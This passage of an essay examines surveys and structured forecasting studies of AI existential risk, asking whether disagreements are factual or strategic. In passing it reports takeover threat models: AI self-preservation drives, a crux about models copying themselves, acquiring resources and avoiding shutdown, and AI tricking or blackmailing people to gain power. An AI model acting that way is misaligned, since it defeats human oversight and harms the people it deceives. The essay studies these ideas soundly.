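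Two other results suggest that unfamiliarity doesn't have a large effect. Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, although most of them didn't know the technical name for that argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a much larger survey in 2023. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the same as the median for the whole sample, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

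On this evidence, unfamiliarity sometimes accompanies low concern, but nobody has shown that it causes much of it.

### Forecasts and priorities among people who are already worried

A better test of the factual account is whether forecasts predict priorities among people who all worry about AI. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the attendees. Fifty-nine of them allowed their answers to be published.

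The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Although the respondents shared a professional interest in preventing catastrophe, a quarter of them put the probability at 14% or less and another quarter put it at 50% or more.

Some of this spread probably arises because respondents understand "disempowerment" differently. One would not use the word if human preferences kept a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A third asked how much control most people already have over their lives.

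The attendees also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only -0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, a correlation at least that strong would arise about 6% of the time if timelines and risk estimates were unrelated. Most of the disagreement about risk must have other sources, such as differing views on how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or on how sensibly governments would react.

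Timelines were more clearly related to priorities. The organisers asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various problems, including takeover by AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this problem, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The average across all respondents leaned slightly towards fewer.

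This is unusually direct evidence that a factual belief can predict a strategic preference, even among people who agree that the problem matters. One possible reason is that someone who expects AGI in five years sees little time left to solve the technical problem, while someone who expects it in fifteen can leave more of the work to others. But timelines predicted preferences only on average, and the survey didn't establish that timelines caused the priorities.

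The question asked about changes to current spending, so respondents could want fewer resources for a danger they considered serious. One explained that their answers focused mainly on which problems seemed most neglected. The option that the most respondents wanted to give more resources, 43 of 59, was "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power, for instance to create a permanent authoritarian state.

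Beliefs about feasibility also influenced the answers. One respondent wanted much more work on a slowdown or moratorium, and accepted that one would be hard to achieve but thought the alternatives even more fragile. In terms of the decision model, this person compared two ways of reducing the same risk without having to estimate its size. When the organisers asked which fields most needed significant new investment, only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research. Advocacy, policy, pressure on companies and US-China relations all ranked higher.

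The guest list may have influenced these results. A critic who works on existential risk complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, promoted memos by prominent members of that group, and then presented a poll of the guests as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another critic said the missing groups might include campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers.

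The organisers accepted that the event had selected for people concerned about existential risk, but disputed how far the memos had influenced the answers. They had highlighted some memos at first, but soon ranked all the memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones ranked poorly. They also thought that many people had answered the survey before reading the memos. They saw the wide variation in the leaders' opinions as the main finding.

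That defence answers the charge of manipulation better than the charge of selection. A sample in which nobody puts the danger below 5% contains no real sceptics, so it provides no evidence about disputes between sceptics and campaigners. If people who expect AGI in 2080 and see little danger never attend, the remaining guests are also more alike than researchers in general, which tends to weaken any correlation between timelines and risk. The correlation may therefore be stronger than -0.25 in the wider field.

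### How wording moves the answers

To explain why two forecasts differ, we first have to know whether the forecasters answered the same question. The 2023 AI Impacts survey remains the best demonstration of how much the question matters, although it is out of date as a guide to opinion because researchers answered it before most of the recent advances in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the survey's results from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

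AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, by the same standard. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

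Respondents received one question or the other at random, so the 69-year gap can't come from a difference between optimists and pessimists. Perhaps "occupations" made people think of nurses and judges, while "tasks" made them think of software. A journalist who quoted one researcher's date for tasks and another's for occupations could report a deep factual disagreement between two people who would have agreed if asked the same question.

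Probability estimates can depend even more on how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. So people who write "5%" may mean only that something is unlikely.

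AI Impacts doubts that rounding up tiny probabilities explains its results. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million but wanted to write a whole number would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if they had all meant tiny numbers. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody in the survey was worried, but it doesn't make the exact figures reliable. AI Impacts calls experts' predictions inconsistent and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

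The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways to check for such effects. One version asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI, another specified that the cause was a failure to control AI, and a third set a limit of 100 years. Each median was either 5% or 10%. The answers about extinction were therefore much more stable than those about automation, at least when the format stayed the same. But AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that many respondents may have had other disasters in mind.

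Forecasts from different surveys are no easier to compare. The summit attendees' median of 2033 is 14 years earlier than the AI Impacts date of 2047 for tasks, but the two groups were forecasting different events. The attendees' definition allowed AI to miss up to a tenth of jobs, while a single task that AI can't do is enough to delay the AI Impacts milestone. Nobody can say how much of the gap is real disagreement until both groups answer the same question.

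Changes over time are also hard to interpret unless the same people answer each time. When a survey with new respondents each year produces earlier dates, researchers may have changed their minds or different researchers may have replied. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, therefore questions one panel of experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that this lets researchers track how individuals change their minds. AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

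### Objections to the questions and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading it. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis before choosing a number. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it.

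Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Her organisation, AI Impacts, dealt more directly with bias in later answers to critics. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the impact of smarter-than-human machines. Dietterich also complained about assumptions, but the three versions of the extinction question that AI Impacts quotes don't ask anyone to assume that such machines will exist.

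These replies largely answer the charge that a few worried people produced the 5% median. Dietterich's point about careful analysis is harder to answer. The survey shows that researchers did not regard catastrophe as impossible, but people can give a probability for a risk they have never studied. Grace accepts part of this, but defends the numbers as a reason to investigate and as evidence against the claim that nobody working in AI is worried.

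The summit's question about extinction and disempowerment closely resembled the AI Impacts question with the 100-year limit, but the median answer was 25% at the summit and 5% or 10% in the AI Impacts survey. Opinion may have changed in the more than two years between the surveys, but most of the difference is probably due to who responded.

### Most researchers are in neither camp

How worried researchers appear can also depend on whether they are asked about priorities or probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. They asked each researcher to name their biggest worry about AI. About 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation.

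That result is compatible with the AI Impacts median. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already here or because they think they can do more about it. Anyone who cites the 3% to show that researchers dismiss existential risk is confusing researchers' priorities with their beliefs.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI is inevitable, and about half of the researchers agreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The same forecast thus goes with more fear in some people and more enthusiasm in others. This is some evidence against the view that forecasts determine policy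 preferences, though the survey didn't define AGI and respondents may have understood the term differently.

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with members of the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues give the size of each group.

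| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. This supports the suspicion that public debate exaggerates how much researchers disagree, since a debate between enthusiasts and sceptics would leave out most of the scientists. But ambivalent scientists may still disagree with each other about whether the risks include extinction and whether the benefits are worth waiting for.

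### Positions without reasons

Surveys usually record what people think and what they want, but not how the two are connected. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about their reasoning between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted some version of the AI takeover story, and two explicitly rejected it. Three favoured slowing AI development, while three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

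Alex Turner and Nora Belrose both objected to a pause, but for different reasons that a tick-box would have missed. Turner said he would prefer AI to develop more slowly, but he opposed the pause proposals because he considered the technical arguments behind them baseless. Belrose argued that a pause would make safety research worse by confining it to weak models, drive other research underground, and make capabilities jump more suddenly once it ended. Turner's objection is mainly about the size of the danger from misaligned AI, and Belrose's is about whether a pause would reduce it. New evidence that AI systems resist control might change Turner's mind, but Belrose would still expect a pause to backfire.

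The experts also disagreed about rhetoric. Four thought that some voices in AI safety put people off by being too extreme or strange. David Krueger thought the community was too timid, and that phrases such as "AI might take over" attract attention and state the concern clearly. This disagreement is about how audiences react, so a survey of risk estimates would not have shown it.

McLean's interviews show that some experts follow a certain line of reasoning, but not how common it is. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic groups, was available. The experts also interpreted the questions differently and didn't all discuss the same topics, so although two rejected the takeover story, the other fifteen didn't necessarily accept it.

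In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The weakness of this figure is that the majority may include people who fear extinction, people who fear mass unemployment, and people who want a modest delay for testing but would oppose a moratorium.

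To find out which of these reasons matter, a survey would have to ask what would change people's minds. It could ask supporters of a slowdown whether they would still want one if they thought catastrophe was a tenth as likely as they do now, and ask opponents whether they would accept one if inspectors could reliably detect secret training runs. Large surveys of researchers have rarely included such questions, but forecasters on opposite sides of the debate have asked each other similar ones in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study designed to find out why they disagree.

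## What structured forecasting between opposed groups shows

Survey respondents don't have to address each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with opposed views of AI risk, asked them for probabilities and given them weeks or months to try to change each other's minds. If the disagreement came from missing information or misunderstood arguments, their forecasts should have moved much closer together. They moved very little in the first project, and the institute designed the second to find out why.

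### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants completed four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

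The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI catastrophe more broadly, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much, but they often agreed about the near future. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

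Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### Eight weeks of argument

The follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, was smaller and more intensive. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project,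 recommended many of them.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count, so the forecasts are not comparable with answers to survey questions that include human disempowerment.

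Participants read background material, debated on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
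|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic's forecast was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release. One sceptic doubled their forecast only because most other people's were higher. The arguments that participants exchanged therefore contributed little to the small convergence in the medians.

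Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. In 2025, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version of the AI study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle has "the limits of adversarial collaboration", where the original report had "potential and pitfalls".

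### Did the groups misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap, beginning with poor engagement or misunderstanding. After the project, they asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves limited weight. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case almost identically. The sceptics correctly listed most of the other side's arguments, including rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI safe goals, and commercial pressure to cut corners.

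However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out the argument that human survival would require many things to go right. The omission matters because this argument mirrors the sceptics' own leading argument.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because being able to list an opponent's arguments is a fairly low standard of understanding. The organisers also didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, and some complained that it hadn't. Still, after so many hours of discussion, it's hard to believe that a better explanation of the arguments would have closed a gap of 20 percentage points.

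The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain most of the gap either. A sceptic might have given a low number only because they expected a few people on remote islands to survive even a major disaster. To check this, the organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The sceptics' answer was ten times their original forecast of existential catastrophe, so the definition had affected their forecasts, but most of the gap remained.

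### How to measure a crux

The gap could also come from different expectations about the next few years. If so, the groups should agree more once they know how those years turn out. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas for revealing questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers then worked out the chance of catastrophe if it didn't.

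Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the question. The formula is

VOI = P(C) × K[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × K[P(U if not C), P(U)].

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

K[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The measure gives the expected improvement in a forecaster's score from replacing q with p, if p is correct. Because it uses logarithms, a change of a given size counts for more when the starting probability is very low, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for much more than a move from 15% to 15.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also express each value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value to that person of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In their example, Alice puts the risk of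 catastrophe at 20% and the chance of the event at 35%. She would raise her risk estimate to 28% if the event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The question is worth 2.08% of the maximum to her, which was a high score by the study's standards.

Value of discrimination measures how much closer to agreement two people should be once they know the answer. The disagreement between probabilities a and b is D = K[a, b] + K[b, a]. The value of discrimination is the current D minus the average of D if the event happens and D if it doesn't. It is negative when knowing the answer should drive the two people further apart.

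To calculate that average, the organisers need one probability for the event, but the two people usually disagree about it. Rosenberg and colleagues convert each person's probability into odds, multiply the two odds together and take the square root. The choice of compromise can change the answer considerably.

### An invented example

Suppose Clara is concerned about AI risk, Sam is a sceptic, and the question is whether AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030. The numbers are invented. Clara gives the event a 40% chance. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 29% if it happened and 14% if it didn't, so her present estimate is 0.4 × 29% + 0.6 × 14% = 20%. Sam gives the event a 5% chance. He would put the risk at 1% if it happened and about 0.07% if it didn't, so his estimate is about 0.12%.

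The gap between the groups is 19.88 percentage points. It would grow to 28 points if the event happened and shrink to about 13.9 if it didn't. The table shows the average gap for three probabilities of the event.

| Probability used | Chance of event | Expected gap | Narrowing in points | Narrowing measured by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's | 40% | 19.56 | 0.32 | 18% |
| The compromise | 16% | 16.15 | 3.73 | 25% |
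| Sam's | 5% | 14.63 | 5.25 | 28% |

In percentage points, the expected narrowing is sixteen times as large with Sam's probability as with Clara's. If Clara's 40% is right, her estimate should stay at 20% on average, because it is already the average of the two estimates she might end up with. Sam's should rise from 0.12% to about 0.44%. If Sam's 5% is right, his estimate should stay at 0.12% on average, while Clara's should fall from 20% to 14.75%.

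The measure D uses logarithms, so it gives more weight to Sam's move from 0.12% to 1%, and the choice of probability matters less. But neither of them believes the compromise figure of 16%, so neither expects the amount of narrowing it produces.

### What the best questions would settle

The strongest crux by 2030 was a forecasting question about whether METR or a similar project would conclude that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. METR is an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe. The question was the most convergent one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

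The median pair by this measure were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both pseudonyms). Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes the compromise probability about 22%. If METR reported the finding, Yael's estimate of the risk would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

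Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement, which they express as a fall in the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. But the 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is roughly one point.

The groups would converge mainly if nothing alarming happened, because the concerned participants would then become a little less worried. Even if both groups accepted a positive finding as striking evidence of danger, their median estimates of the risk would differ by a factor of 25. The median sceptic's would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would be 25%. The median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

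The expected changes are small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of their estimate rising above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. The organisers also asked about each event separately, and several alarming events together might change a sceptic's mind even if none would alone. Similarly, Ben in the moratorium example changed his recommendation only when he accepted both of Anna's numbers.

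Six of the questions had no value to the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. People who argue about these topics as a proxy for AI risk are unlikely to change each other's minds about that risk.

The best questions for one group were mostly of little interest to the other. Each group would learn the most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. For concerned participants, the best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would come to put the risk at 5% or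 more.

If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. It is more likely that the researchers won't halve them, and the concerned participants would then become somewhat more worried. In expectation, this question would therefore increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

Group loyalty or reasonable trust could produce this pattern, and the study can't separate the two. Rosenberg and colleagues favour reasonable trust, because when people whose judgement you respect change their minds, that suggests they have seen surprising new evidence.

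### Near agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expect different things in the long run. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: human extinction, a fall of more than half in the population, and median human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table shows each group's median forecasts of when at least one of these would happen, which don't have to add up to 100%.

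| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They disagreed mostly about when it would come. The concerned group placed almost all the risk in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years.

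Those totals include outcomes that people would survive, so they don't show that the groups agree about extinction. The concerned group's median forecast that AI would intentionally cause extinction before 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was about 0.02%. The sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state (4% against 2%). Also, nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years.

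Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

The sceptics explained this 405-year gap by arguing that some important tasks would still need people, as self-driving cars do. They also expected robots to improve more slowly than software, and thought an AI would need physical abilities to gain power over the physical world. Society might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic put the chance of this by 2100 at about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned group replied that human-level AI would speed up AI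 research, and that an AI without robots could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it.

The groups also disagreed about what goals AI systems would have. Sceptics accepted that dangerous goals were possible but saw no strong reason to think they were much more likely than harmless ones. Concerned participants expected instrumental convergence to make nearly any ambitious goal dangerous to people.

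These disagreements are factual, but they concern the middle of the century and later, so evidence from the next few years can only partly settle them. People who disagree about these questions may also have different priorities, as summit attendees with shorter and longer timelines did.

People who agree that an event will happen can still disagree about what it would imply for AI risk. The organisers asked about "transformative" growth, defined as the world economy growing, by 2070, to more than 15% above its level in any earlier year. Both groups were split. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very capable AI, while others saw it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful.

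### Different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues found a fourth source of disagreement behind these forecasts, one that isn't specific to AI. Sceptics started from the observations that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

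A concerned participant known as Teshi explained how this changes a forecast. Sceptics ask what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people do the same with what would have to go right for humanity to survive. In an invented example with five independent events that each have a 50% chance, the first method gives an extinction risk of about 3% and the second gives about 97%. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, so the answer depends on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default.

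The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, partly because superintelligence has no close historical precedent. Sceptics thought that such arguments usually fail in a complicated world, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Stella, a concerned participant, saw merit in the sceptics' view, writing that long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

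The two groups didn't share the prior that Aumann's theorem assumes, and exchanging opinions gave them little new evidence that could have overcome this difference. Their disagreement was still factual, but people who disagree about what counts as evidence can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same test result.

### Worldview or special pleading?

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to calling this a general difference in worldview. Concerned people who trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects have a consistent method, whether good or bad. But if they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be relaxing their usual standards for an idea they are attached to. The study covered only AI, so it can't show whether they trust such arguments on other subjects.

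Another commenter suggested a more innocent explanation. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence or a technology that killed everyone, so a sceptic can point to the historical record. Anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain why the future will be different, and the explanation will probably have several steps. On this view, concerned people rely on theory because of the position they are defending, and might not otherwise prefer it.

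A commenter replied that this explains the concerned group's behaviour but doesn't make their forecasts more reliable. The commenter argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. If such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a record of accurate prediction, its supporters should take that as a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The commenter also thought that AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased than superforecasters, because the researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

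This reply works better as a warning against very high confidence than as a defence of the sceptics' numbers, because a general distrust of long arguments doesn't by itself show that the risk is closer to 0.1% than to 5%. The sceptics also used long arguments to explain why AI would take until 2450 to displace humanity.

The tournament offers a little evidence about special pleading. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. This suggests the groups differ both in their general approach and in something specific to AI. A better test would be to ask the same people to judge multi-step arguments on unrelated subjects, and Rosenberg and colleagues propose this kind of research.

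### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
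| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results are evidence against the assumption that AI would change as slowly as most things do. But both groups expected clean energy technology to advance faster than it did, and superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all the questions. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. The sceptics' starting assumption therefore worked well in general but badly for AI, which is roughly what the concerned participants had claimed.

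The scores don't show whose estimate for 2100 is better. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Four related questions about test scores are also a small sample. They measure what AI can do, but much of the dispute is about what goals it will have and how society will respond. More evidence will come from questions due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

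At least one question from the adversarial collaboration already appears to have an answer. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. A panel of experts makes the formal decision on the forecasting question, and they would have to agree that AI supplied the key parts of the solution.

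In 2023, the median sceptic gave this event a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. But it was a poor crux, because the median sceptic expected to learn nothing from it about the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, so the news should make that person slightly less worried. Williams asks in the subtitle whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The participants' 2023 forecasts imply that most of them would have said no.

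Participants might react to an event differently from how they predicted they would. Those concerned about AI risk often said that new AI policies would hardly change their risk estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention.

The METR question has a deadline of 31 December 2030. A positive answer requires an evaluator to find all three abilities, in real-world conditions or a close simulation. An AI that resisted being switched off in a laboratory test but couldn't copy itself or acquire resources wouldn't count. Participants may have imagined very different events. A sceptic might picture a model that technically meets the criteria but is easy to contain, while a concerned participant might picture one that governments can't stop. Some of their apparent disagreement about what a positive result would mean could therefore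 come from interpreting the question differently.

### How far the results reach

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate how divided researchers are in general. Many of the rankings are also uncertain because each group had only 11 people. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their participants and found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise, although the top few were more stable.

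The conditional forecasts are even less reliable. One question was about two AI disasters of increasing size before 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. In the version that participants considered for about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

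The main limitation in judging whether disputes about AI risk are about facts or strategy is that nobody asked the participants what should be done. The closest question was whether governments would enforce an international pause of at least six months in AI capabilities research by 2030. The groups' forecasts were similar, at 3% for the sceptics and 5% for the concerned. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 9% if a pause happened and about 22% if it didn't. The median sceptic's estimate would barely change.

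These answers don't show how much of the reduction participants would attribute to the pause itself, since a world that had agreed to one would probably differ in other ways too. They also don't show who would support a campaign for a pause, though some sceptics might. One wrote that a 1% risk was high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. If many sceptics think this way, the two groups could disagree greatly about the danger and still want many of the same precautions.

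## What analysis of recorded arguments shows

Many people have explained their views on AI at length in public, so researchers can compare their arguments without recruiting them for a study. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down guests' arguments in hundreds of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differ mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. The method is good at finding factual disagreements, but it would miss or mislabel many disagreements about strategy and nearly all disagreements about rhetoric.

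### From interviews to premises

The interviews typically last two or three hours and come from almost all of the podcast's first 493 episodes. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or an evaluation. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, did each task independently, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their answers and produced the final version.

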